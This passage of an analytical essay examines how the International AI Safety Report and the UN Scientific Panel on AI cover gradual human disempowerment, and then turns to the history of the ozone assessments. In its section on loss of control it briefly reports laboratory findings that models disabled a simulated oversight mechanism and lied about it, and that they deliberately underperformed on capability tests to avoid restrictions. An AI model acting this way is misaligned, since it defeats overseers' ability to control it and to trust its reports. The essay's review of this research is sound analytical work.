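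The second edition reduced this to a footnote, which defines passive loss of control as a society coming to rely too heavily on widely used AI to make decisions or perform other important functions. This definition is wider than the earlier one and closer to gradual disempowerment. But the footnote appears only to explain that the section will not cover such scenarios, and it refers readers to the section on human autonomy, which it says "partly" discusses similar ones.

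The difference in treatment is partly due to the kinds of evidence available. Researchers can test an AI model for the capabilities that active loss of control would require. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues described, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. There is no comparable experiment on a ministry that slowly stops checking its software's recommendations. Researchers would have to observe real organisations over years to find evidence of that.

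This explains the imbalance but does not fully justify it. Active loss of control is also hypothetical, and the second edition found that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. It still gave the subject about eight pages because the possible harm is extreme. Kulveit and colleagues think that passive processes could end just as badly. By the same reasoning, the report could have given these processes a page or two, covering what is known, what is disputed and what researchers would need to measure.

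The section does include some of the relevant causes, as conditions that make active loss of control more likely. The second edition lists three features of the setting in which people use an AI system: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. It also says that economic incentives, strategic pressures and the expected advantages of early adoption influence decisions about these features. The same pressures could move decisions away from people even if every AI system behaved as its owners wished.

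### Labour markets

The Safety Report covers the labour market better than any other part of the gradual disempowerment argument. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, whether by helping workers or replacing them. Most experiments in real workplaces had found productivity gains of 15% to 30%.

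People had adopted AI quickly but unevenly. Over half of the working-age population used it in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. The share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. In an earlier survey of American firms, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

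The effects on employment were less clear. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but had held steady or grown among older workers. A freelance platform offered slightly fewer writing jobs after the release of ChatGPT, but demand increased for some complementary skills, such as machine learning programming.

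The second edition of the International AI Safety Report presented two views of AI's longer-term effects on wages and employment. Some economists note that earlier waves of automation caused hardship for displaced workers, but many workers later saw strong gains in real wages, and this might happen again. Others argue that wages and employment could fall substantially if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. For this second view, the report cited work by Korinek and Suh, which Kulveit and colleagues also used for their model of wages that rise before they collapse. The report traced much of the disagreement to whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people. It also said that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

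According to the section, few data link actual AI use to employment, particularly outside the United States, so most studies use "exposure", an estimate of how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job. Researchers have also done little work on which new jobs AI creates, and studies of retraining have produced mixed results.

The more important limit for gradual disempowerment is that the second edition treats the loss of work as a problem of jobs, wages and inequality. The first edition also reported that displaced workers may earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years after finding new work, and that their risk of death rises sharply in the first year after losing a job. These are good reasons for governments to support workers. However, the second edition's labour section does not discuss the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expected even if the state replaced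 lost income. A government could follow the section's evidence, compensate every displaced worker, and still fail to address what Kulveit and colleagues consider the main danger.

### Human autonomy

The second edition's main addition on systemic risk was a section on human autonomy. It defines autonomy as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This requires motives that are genuinely one's own, the freedom to act, and the skills to understand and plan. The section covers how AI might weaken each.

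The first concern is that people may lose skills they no longer practise. Bengio and colleagues cited a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower for critical thinking. However, the participants rated their own habits, and people who think less critically may simply use AI more.

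Automation bias has stronger experimental support. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. This matters for passive loss of control because many safeguards rely on a person reviewing what an AI system proposes. If reviewers routinely accept the proposals, an organisation may lose most of its human oversight while still formally requiring review.

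The International AI Safety Report discusses AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, at length. Some have tens of millions of users. Several studies found that heavy use was associated with loneliness and less contact with other people, while others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect. OpenAI reported possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. About 0.07% showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, which the report estimates to be roughly 490,000 people. The report notes that these figures do not establish that chatbots caused the problems.

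Some of the evidence is relevant to culture as well as to individuals. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. Chatbots also often give answers that match what users already think. If hundreds of millions of people form their opinions with the help of a few similar systems, a society's ideas could change considerably even if each person changes only slightly. The studies cited in the section measured individuals, so they can support this concern but not confirm it.

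The passage closest to gradual disempowerment appears under the heading of evidence gaps. The report describes an argument that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which might weaken the accountability of institutions. It adds that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate "across interconnected economic, political, and social systems" until they crossed thresholds with wider effects. Here it cites work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher in the 2026 writing group, who distinguishes sudden, "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. The report calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects.

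That judgement seems to describe the evidence fairly, but its placement is less helpful. An official who reads only the section's key findings will learn about automation bias and companion apps but not about this possibility. The section also does not indicate what data would make the possibility less speculative.

### The economy, the state and culture

The Safety Report covers the three domains of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unevenly. It treats the economy in the most detail, though it focuses mainly on employment and income. Its coverage of culture is partial. The autonomy section describes how AI affects what people believe and whom they talk to, and a separate section deals with deliberate manipulation. Neither discusses at any length what might happen if AI systems, and not only people, increasingly produced and selected the ideas that spread.

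The state receives the least attention. Neither edition has a section on what happens to political representation if governments no longer need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers or officials. In passages on other subjects, the first edition notes that governments may delegate too much under competitive pressure, and the second mentions institutional accountability and the incentives governments have to deploy AI before anyone has carefully evaluated its effects.

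The second edition contains little on the feedback between domains beyond the sentence about interconnected systems. This feedback is particularly difficult to cover in a report divided into separate risks, because the people who write about jobs and the people who write about beliefs have no obvious place to discuss how jobs and beliefs affect each other.

Structural causes are more prominent in the chapter on risk management. Bengio and colleagues explained that private actors have less incentive to prevent harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They noted that competition penalises cautious companies and may also penalise cautious countries, and that such problems persist even when good evidence is available. An account of structural risk could include all these points, but the chapter presents these pressures as obstacles to managing other risks,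 not as a possible source of harm in their own right.

The remedies have a similar limit. The second edition has a section on societal resilience, a society's capacity to resist, absorb and recover from harm. Its summary describes stronger infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures mostly prepare for shocks, but gradual disempowerment might happen without one, and it would weaken the institutions meant to organise the recovery.

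### Disputes about scope

The interim report drew complaints about its narrow focus and, from Ireland's representative, its negative tone. The second edition is more open to the first complaint because its writers deliberately covered fewer topics.

They gave three reasons. First, the report should concentrate on "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities, because uncertainty is greatest there and careful analysis is most useful. Second, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, emphasised frontier risks, though it also recognised wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. Third, a narrower report would complement the work of other bodies, especially the UN Panel.

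The first reason supports covering gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens as AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do, so the risk depends on advances at the frontier, and it is uncertain. It fits the definition of an emerging risk better than some topics the writers kept, such as the use of AI for scams, which is already well documented. The writers may reasonably have thought there was too little research to support a section. If so, they left the topic out for lack of evidence, not because it was outside the report's scope.

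The third reason is sensible as a division of labour, but when the second edition appeared in February 2026, the UN Panel had not yet published anything, so governments had no guarantee that it would cover the topics the Safety Report had dropped. The footnote explaining the change lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics. It does not mention market concentration, so readers have no specific explanation for why that section was removed.

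Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to create monopolies, or to help politicians strengthen their hold on power against their opponents, does not receive the attention it deserves. He was talking about the media and people in general, but his comment still seems at odds with an edition that no longer has a section on market concentration. The report does not have to reflect his own priorities, since he has final responsibility for it but shares discretion over the content with the other writers.

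The opposite criticism is that experts should spend less effort on speculative dangers. Some researchers cited in the second edition argue that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Anyone who agrees with them will think eight pages on the subject are too many, and probably won't want a section on gradual disempowerment either, since there is even less direct evidence for it.

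The writers handle speculation by separating well-supported risks from uncertain ones and stating what kind of evidence each rests on. They describe the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities as robust, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This approach is reasonable and would work equally well for slow societal change. The second edition includes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, developed with the OECD, which range from stagnation to acceleration. A later edition could use similar scenarios to explore how far employers and governments might come to rely on AI in each, without having to predict which will occur.

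## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN Panel has a broader remit than the Safety Report. It can assess any non-military effect of AI on any country, and its 40 members include economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist as well as computer scientists. Its first report, published in July 2026, covers the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, the dependence of other countries on them, and the weakening of a shared sense of what is true. It also cites a scenario in which workers lose almost their entire share of national income. But the members treated these as separate problems and did not discuss what might happen to people's influence over institutions that no longer needed them.

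### Resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed in principle to create a scientific panel. The UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, drawing on existing research. They may also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary.

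The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Governments can nominate candidates and share their views with the Panel's two co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution does not let them approve or amend the report. This arrangement is close to what the UN advisory body had recommended, which was a panel with a wide remit and editorial independence.

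The Panel's mandate to assess "impacts" easily covers slow, structural harm. The mandate's one explicit limit is that it excludes military AI, so the Panel cannot assess the part of the gradual disempowerment argument about what might happen if armies needed far fewer soldiers. The Panel can still examine police forces, tax offices and courts.

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups at which the Panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch briefing that the two bodies are separate because the Panel's work would become "very politicized" if it made policy recommendations.

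The Panel's funding and future are not secure. The UN must support it from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund did so for the first report. At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate, although the first members' terms run until February 2029. Closing the Panel early would particularly damage the study of slow harms, which depends on comparable assessments over many years.

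### The vote on the members

The General Assembly appointed the first members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Secretary-General had chosen the nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

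The American representative, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything and had not yet published any findings, so her objection was to the UN having any role in AI.

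The United States also objected late, having let the resolution on the Panel pass at the August 2025 meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States insisted on a vote at that meeting on a different resolution, about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States.

As with the Safety Report, the United States withheld political support but American scientists took part. The Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. China and Germany also have two each, and the other 34 members each come from a different country. The American vote could not stop the Panel, but it gave officials in Washington an easy reason to ignore its reports.

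Other governments had narrower reservations. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, citing what it said were close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China said that helping countries build their own AI capacity should be a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large group of developing countries) and China, asked for fair inclusion in AI governance. The speakers were mostly concerned with how countries would share in AI's benefits and in decisions about it, which a report on gradual disempowerment would not have addressed.

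### Writing by broad consensus

The panel's members first met in March 2026. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa said that writing the *Preliminary Report* took about a month and a half. The panel published it on 1 July. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

The members described the report as "a broad consensus" and stated that nobody had to endorse every point in it. This is looser than unanimity, because a member can accept a sentence they doubt instead of blocking the whole text. The Safety Report uses a different procedure, in which the chair has final responsibility for the content.

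Ressa gave a stricter account at the launch. She told journalists that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and the most contested findings require the most evidence and negotiation. Taken literally, this conflicts with the report's statement that members need not endorse everything. She was probably describing how the drafting worked in practice, with members cutting or softening whatever met serious resistance.

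A process like this would tend to exclude gradual disempowerment, because several premises of the argument are disputed, there is little direct evidence for it, and the members had only weeks to negotiate. Its absence therefore does not show that the members considered and rejected it. Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, which suggests that evidence and time may have been greater obstacles than politics.

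The Panel can also include contested ideas because its mandate requires it to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The members did this for economic forecasts by setting very different estimates side by side. Unlike the IPCC, they did not use a fixed confidence scale, so readers have to check the references to find out whether a statement rests on a randomised trial, a theoretical model or somebody's warning.

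The haste also shows in small errors. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the economic chapter gives the earlier year as 1940. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous". Neither error affects a major finding, but the panel depends on its credibility and should have caught them.

The members also sometimes broke the rule against prescribing policy. They wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of persuasive systems, not only the content they produce. They also suggested the UN as a promising host for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Given these recommendations, the Panel could have discussed how to preserve human influence without departing much further from its mandate.

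### Concentration and dependency

The *Preliminary Report* covers power in more detail than the second edition of the Safety Report, which dropped its section on market concentration. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked computers that train or run AI systems) was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. These figures show where the computers are, not who uses them or profits from them, and they leave out smaller and unknown clusters. A journalist at the launch exaggerated these figures by saying that the two countries controlled about 90% of "global AI computing power".

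In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions in all other countries produced 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. At some stages of the supply chain, such as AI chip design, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The Panel concluded that private firms therefore make many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities internally.

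The members warned that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". They did not define authoritarian capture or explain how it would happen. The phrase seems to mean that whoever controls the most capable AI could use it to take or keep power without public consent. A later passage on the risk of authoritarianism cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis's book *Technofeudalism* and an article on "technofascism" by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher and Panel member. Both are works of political argument, so they give grounds for concern but do not establish how likely the outcome is.

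Authoritarian capture also differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody gains from it. In the process Kulveit and colleagues described, people could lose influence without any person or group taking it. The two dangers may even call for opposite remedies. Dividing AI among many more companies would make capture harder, but it would also intensify competition, which is one of the main pressures to hand decisions to AI.

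The members discussed competition only briefly, writing that shared international standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" between corporations and between countries. Ressa made the point more broadly in the press release, saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The report contains no comparably general statement about structural risk.

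It discusses dependency mainly as a relationship between countries. Most UN members rely on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs. They may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards, and a supplier that can withdraw computing power can use that threat to coerce them. The suggested responses include local data centres, training, AI models that anyone can download and run, and coalitions of countries that pool their resources.

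These measures would strengthen governments, but not necessarily their citizens. A country could build its own data centres, train its own models and stop depending on foreign suppliers, while its ministries came to rely on those models and no longer needed their officials' judgement. By the Panel's account, that country would have gained influence, but Kulveit and colleagues would ask how much its people still had.

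A related tension appears in how the members treated adoption. They presented low use of AI in poorer countries largely as a missed opportunity, often with good reason. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and thousands avoided blindness because an existing care network could treat them. Helping a clinic reach more patients is hardly a step towards disempowerment, but the report offers no way to tell when AI has moved from supporting people's work to removing the need for them.

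### The full-automation scenario

The Panel came closest to describing a mechanism for economic disempowerment in one sentence of its chapter on the economy. In a full-automation scenario from Korinek and Suh, economic output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines perform more than about 80% of tasks.

Workers could become poorer in an economy ten times as large if labour's share of output fell far enough, because total pay is that share multiplied by output. Suppose output is 100 at first and everything not paid to workers goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other capital. The 6% and 1% shares in this table illustrate the fall and do not come from the scenario.

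| | Before automation | Labour's share at 6% | Labour's share at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paid to workers | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Paid to owners of capital | 40 | 940 | 990 |

At a share of 6%, workers as a group earn exactly what they did before, although they receive a far smaller part of the total. Below 6%, they earn less than before. At 1%, the income of capital owners has grown almost 25 times and workers' pay has fallen by five sixths, although gross domestic product would look excellent in all three cases.

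Pay could collapse even while people still perform a fifth of all tasks. Economists usually reason that human work is a bottleneck as long as many tasks require it, so cheap machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable and can raise wages. But as machines take over more tasks, displaced workers compete for those that are left. Eventually there are more workers than these tasks can usefully employ, and the extra workers have to compete directly with machines. From then on, a worker can earn little more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

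The members discussed only income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would also lose influence. If wages made up 1% of national income, companies would have little reason to design products for people who live on wages. A strike would threaten only a tiny part of output. Governments that now depend on taxing workers would have to raise the money elsewhere.

On this last step, the members came close to making the political argument. They noted that a shift from labour to capital could cause budget problems in countries that tax labour, and they listed the future of such tax systems as a subject for further study. But their concern was lost revenue, which a government could replace by taxing AI profits. Its citizens would still lose leverage over it, as in Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states.

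The scenario is a conditional result from a model, and the Panel gave it no date or probability. The Panel presented it alongside much smaller estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period. The Panel also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030. However, a footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth, which would make AI's contribution smaller.

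Whether the scenario is plausible depends heavily on how well machines can replace people in the last human tasks. The Panel cited work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on "weak links", parts of production that hold back everything else. If people remain essential to some of these, their work could become more valuable as the rest becomes cheap, and they would keep some bargaining power. If machines can do the same work or find a way around it, the constraint disappears. The Panel did not judge which is more likely, but it noted that assumptions about substitution can change forecasts substantially and that weak effects today do not rule out large ones later.

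Their general advice was to consider tasks, new kinds of work and job quality "rather than simple displacement". In support, they cited research finding that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence about earlier technologies, but weaker evidence about a technology that might also do the new jobs, which is the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

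American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment declines of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel called this difference evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but it is a rather strong conclusion to draw from these data. The American figure is for one age group in particular occupations and the Danish result is broader, so some of the gap could come from what the researchers measured.

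### Shared reality, skills and oversight

The Panel's strongest warning about slow harm concerns "epistemic erosion", the gradual weakening of a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood. The members linked it to the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain because deepfakes make real evidence easier to deny, and to "synthetic consensus", AI-generated content that gives a false impression of wide public agreement.

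There is good evidence that AI can persuade people. In one study, further training after a model's initial development made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions increased its persuasiveness by up to a further 27%. Between 15% and 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion were rated as likely misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. In a laboratory experiment, one such model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points.

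Evidence of erosion across a whole society is much weaker. The members relied on a 2019 law review article for the concept itself, which predates today's chatbots. They also cited a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year, a number too small to show that citizens generally have become worse at recognising the truth. The experiments also do not show how long changes of opinion last once people return to their usual sources of information and argue with one another.

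One finding in the report connects the state and culture, two of the domains in the gradual disempowerment argument. A study across 37 countries found that large language models give more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. The Panel inferred that governments now have a stronger incentive to control their media, because what the media publish can become training data and influence what AI systems tell people. A government's power over the press at home could therefore affect opinion abroad, which could in turn protect the government. The Panel did not develop the point, but it is the clearest example in the report of the two domains reinforcing each other's effects.

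In discussing culture, the members also noted that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI for only a small fraction of them. They warned that systems trained on similar material could make knowledge and culture more uniform and marginalise less common perspectives. This loss, too, would fall on particular peoples and cultures. The report does not consider what would happen if AI systems produced and selected most cultural material in every language.

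On skills, the members described a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without AI, but those who relied on it underperformed when researchers later tested what they had learned. A tutoring system that gave hints and guided students through the steps improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to learning. People can therefore lose skills without noticing, because their results improve while they have the tool. The experiment also shows that better design can prevent much of this loss, so it is less inevitable than the gradual disempowerment argument might suggest.

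Weaker skills would matter most for people who have to supervise AI. The Panel noted that adding a human reviewer to an automated process "does not automatically improve outcomes" and that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. These observations apply to passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop checking what AI systems do, but the Panel's discussion of loss of control is about systems that deceive their users or resist shutdown.

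The members also listed possible long-term developments in AI, including systems that organise and improve themselves and AI becoming "deeply embedded as an economic actor". An economy in which AI systems buy, sell and invest is central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people might lose influence. In the report, this possibility is part of one bullet point, with no discussion of its consequences.

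### Evidence of a cumulative process

The *Preliminary Report* does not use the word "disempowerment" or cite Kulveit and colleagues among its 386 references. It uses "structural risks" once, for threats to reliable information and civic participation. Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to the idea of disempowerment at the launch. According to the UN transcript, he warned that governments and ordinary people would lose their say over the outcome if AI kept advancing without common rules.

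In the chapter on evidence gaps, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that researchers poorly understand how individual interactions with AI lead to effects on society, such as epistemic erosion or changes in civic participation. It said existing evidence provides "snapshots", such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, but "not the cumulative trajectory".

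This is a fair description of the problem, and it is more useful than the Safety Report's "highly speculative" because it identifies the missing evidence. It also qualifies some of the Panel's more confident language. The members wrote that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", with harmful consequences for democracy. Ressa told journalists that the loss of shared reality and democracy was "not speculation" and that the evidence was in the report. The report provides evidence for specific harms and plausible mechanisms, but by the Panel's own account it does not establish how the two are connected.

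If the Panel published the same indicators in every annual report, readers could begin to track changes over time. Labour's share of income would be an obvious choice, since national accounts already record it. The members recommended that governments update their statistics and obtain data from AI developers to track productivity, jobs, wages and the distribution of gains. They did not propose any measure of influence, such as how many public decisions officials still make themselves or how much governments depend on taxes from ordinary workers. The Panel cannot easily collect such data itself, because its mandate is to assess existing research.

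### Overlap with the Safety Report

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel cites the Safety Report eight times, mostly the 2026 edition and once an interim update. The citations support statements about AI progress, companies' control over safety testing, the evidence dilemma, weak governance, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Panel does not cite the Safety Report's findings on jobs or human autonomy, which are the most relevant to gradual disempowerment.

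Sharing a chair and a literature should help the bodies avoid needless contradictions, but it also means that their agreement is not always independent confirmation. For example, the Safety Report, the *Preliminary Report* and *Gradual Disempowerment* all use a model by Korinek and Suh to describe a collapse in wages. A reader of all three might think that three groups had reached the same result, when they were largely repeating one. A serious flaw in the model would therefore affect all three accounts.

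The Safety Report had dropped several subjects partly because its writers expected other bodies, especially the UN Panel, to cover them. This division of labour has mostly worked. The *Preliminary Report* deals with market concentration, unequal access to AI development, bias, privacy and the environment, though it mentions copyright only in passing. Neither report fully discusses gradual disempowerment. The Safety Report's writers had too little evidence on this frontier risk, while the Panel had a wide range of evidence on social effects but no chapter in which to combine it.

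### Thematic briefs

The Panel could fill this gap before its next annual report, because it chooses the subjects of its own briefs. In July 2026, its members said they might cover the environment, child safety, and whether governance measures work. They also mentioned briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets.

The members planned to publish briefs on pressing issues as they arose, which may favour sudden events over slow harms. They also offered to take on new tasks set by governments, so a subject that many governments care about has a better chance of being covered. Capacity-building is a slow problem, but the resolution emphasises it and China had asked the Panel to make it a priority.

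Gradual disempowerment has no triggering event, and no group of governments has asked for an assessment of it. But a brief on the subject would need only the members' agreement and could be fairly modest. It might start from the full-automation scenario and trace the possible effects from wages to consumer spending, then to taxes, and then to political representation. At each step, the members could state what evidence exists and what researchers would have to measure. The brief would draw on economists, political scientists and statisticians, all of whom the Panel can consult under its wide remit.

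## The ozone assessments

Governments have met every year since 1989 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty controlling chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every few years they also receive a scientific assessment written for them. This is probably the best evidence that expert reports can keep bringing officials back to a slow-moving problem.

Ozone loss had much in common with diffuse harm. Ozone in the stratosphere shields people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) puts the layer 9 to 22 miles up. A thinner layer means more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops, but these harms fall on whole populations over decades, and no doctor could trace one patient's cancer to one company's spray cans.

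### From the first warning to the phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands this way.

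The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but policy then stalled, partly because the estimates kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss from continued emissions at about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica* that average October ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, and 300 is typical for the middle latitudes, according to the *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) of the World Meteorological Organization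 (WMO), a UN agency. Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but no model had predicted such a loss.

Scientists now know why this ozone loss happens over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there. Clouds form in this air, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that allow rapid ozone destruction.

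While the ozone hole was still unexplained, Robert Watson of NASA was coordinating about 150 scientists from 11 countries in an international assessment. WMO published it in early 1986 as the three-volume *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. It contained little about the hole and dealt mainly with global ozone. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, summarised its main findings in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991): the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in the atmosphere in ten years, and continued emissions at the 1980 rate could destroy about 9% of the ozone layer by the late twenty-first century.

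In September 1986 the main American industry group and then the chemical company DuPont accepted the case for international limits. Negotiations began that December. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs and halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

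The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had convened, reported on 15 March 1988. Unlike most assessors, its members reanalysed the original measurements. They found that ozone over the heavily populated northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont's chairman had told US senators on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs, but on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making them.

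### Competing explanations of the agreement

Edward Parson gave the assessments a central role in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), his history of the treaty. He argued that an authoritative assessment could change what governments and companies did even when its individual claims were already well known. Before 1986, officials could choose among rival national reports. Once a large international group had agreed on the effects of continued growth in CFCs, negotiators found it much harder to argue that growth was harmless, although they still disagreed about how much to cut.

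Parson thought that the ozone hole had less direct influence on the 1987 agreement. Nobody had yet established its cause, so negotiators set it aside and worked from projections of global ozone loss. The timing supports him, since a NASA research aircraft made some of the clearest measurements linking the hole to chlorine on 16 September 1987, the day the agreement was signed.

The political scientist Karen Litfin weighed the causes differently in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She accepted that the ozone hole was formally excluded from the talks but thought it still influenced them, because it made sudden, unpredicted damage believable and strengthened the case for acting before there was proof. She also emphasised the role of the American officials who selected and framed the findings. In her view, the science of 1986 did not make strong controls inevitable, and someone who preferred to wait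 could have cited the same projections.

Others put more weight on costs. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cited a US government estimate that the Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. American producers also feared domestic rules that would not bind their European competitors, so they preferred an international limit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell more expensive substitutes.

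These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The $3.6 trillion estimate depended on scientific projections of ozone loss. DuPont's reversal is the clearest example of an assessment changing a decision, because the company's patents and costs can hardly have changed between 4 and 24 March. But the Protocol had already committed governments to halving the CFC market, so the Trends Panel probably explains the timing of DuPont's exit better than what made the exit possible.

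*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation together. This seems right, though the paper does not rank them. The 1986 assessment narrowed the argument, the ozone hole added urgency, and the industry's position made agreement easier. One case cannot show whether an assessment would have been enough without the other two factors.

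### Article 6 and the three panels

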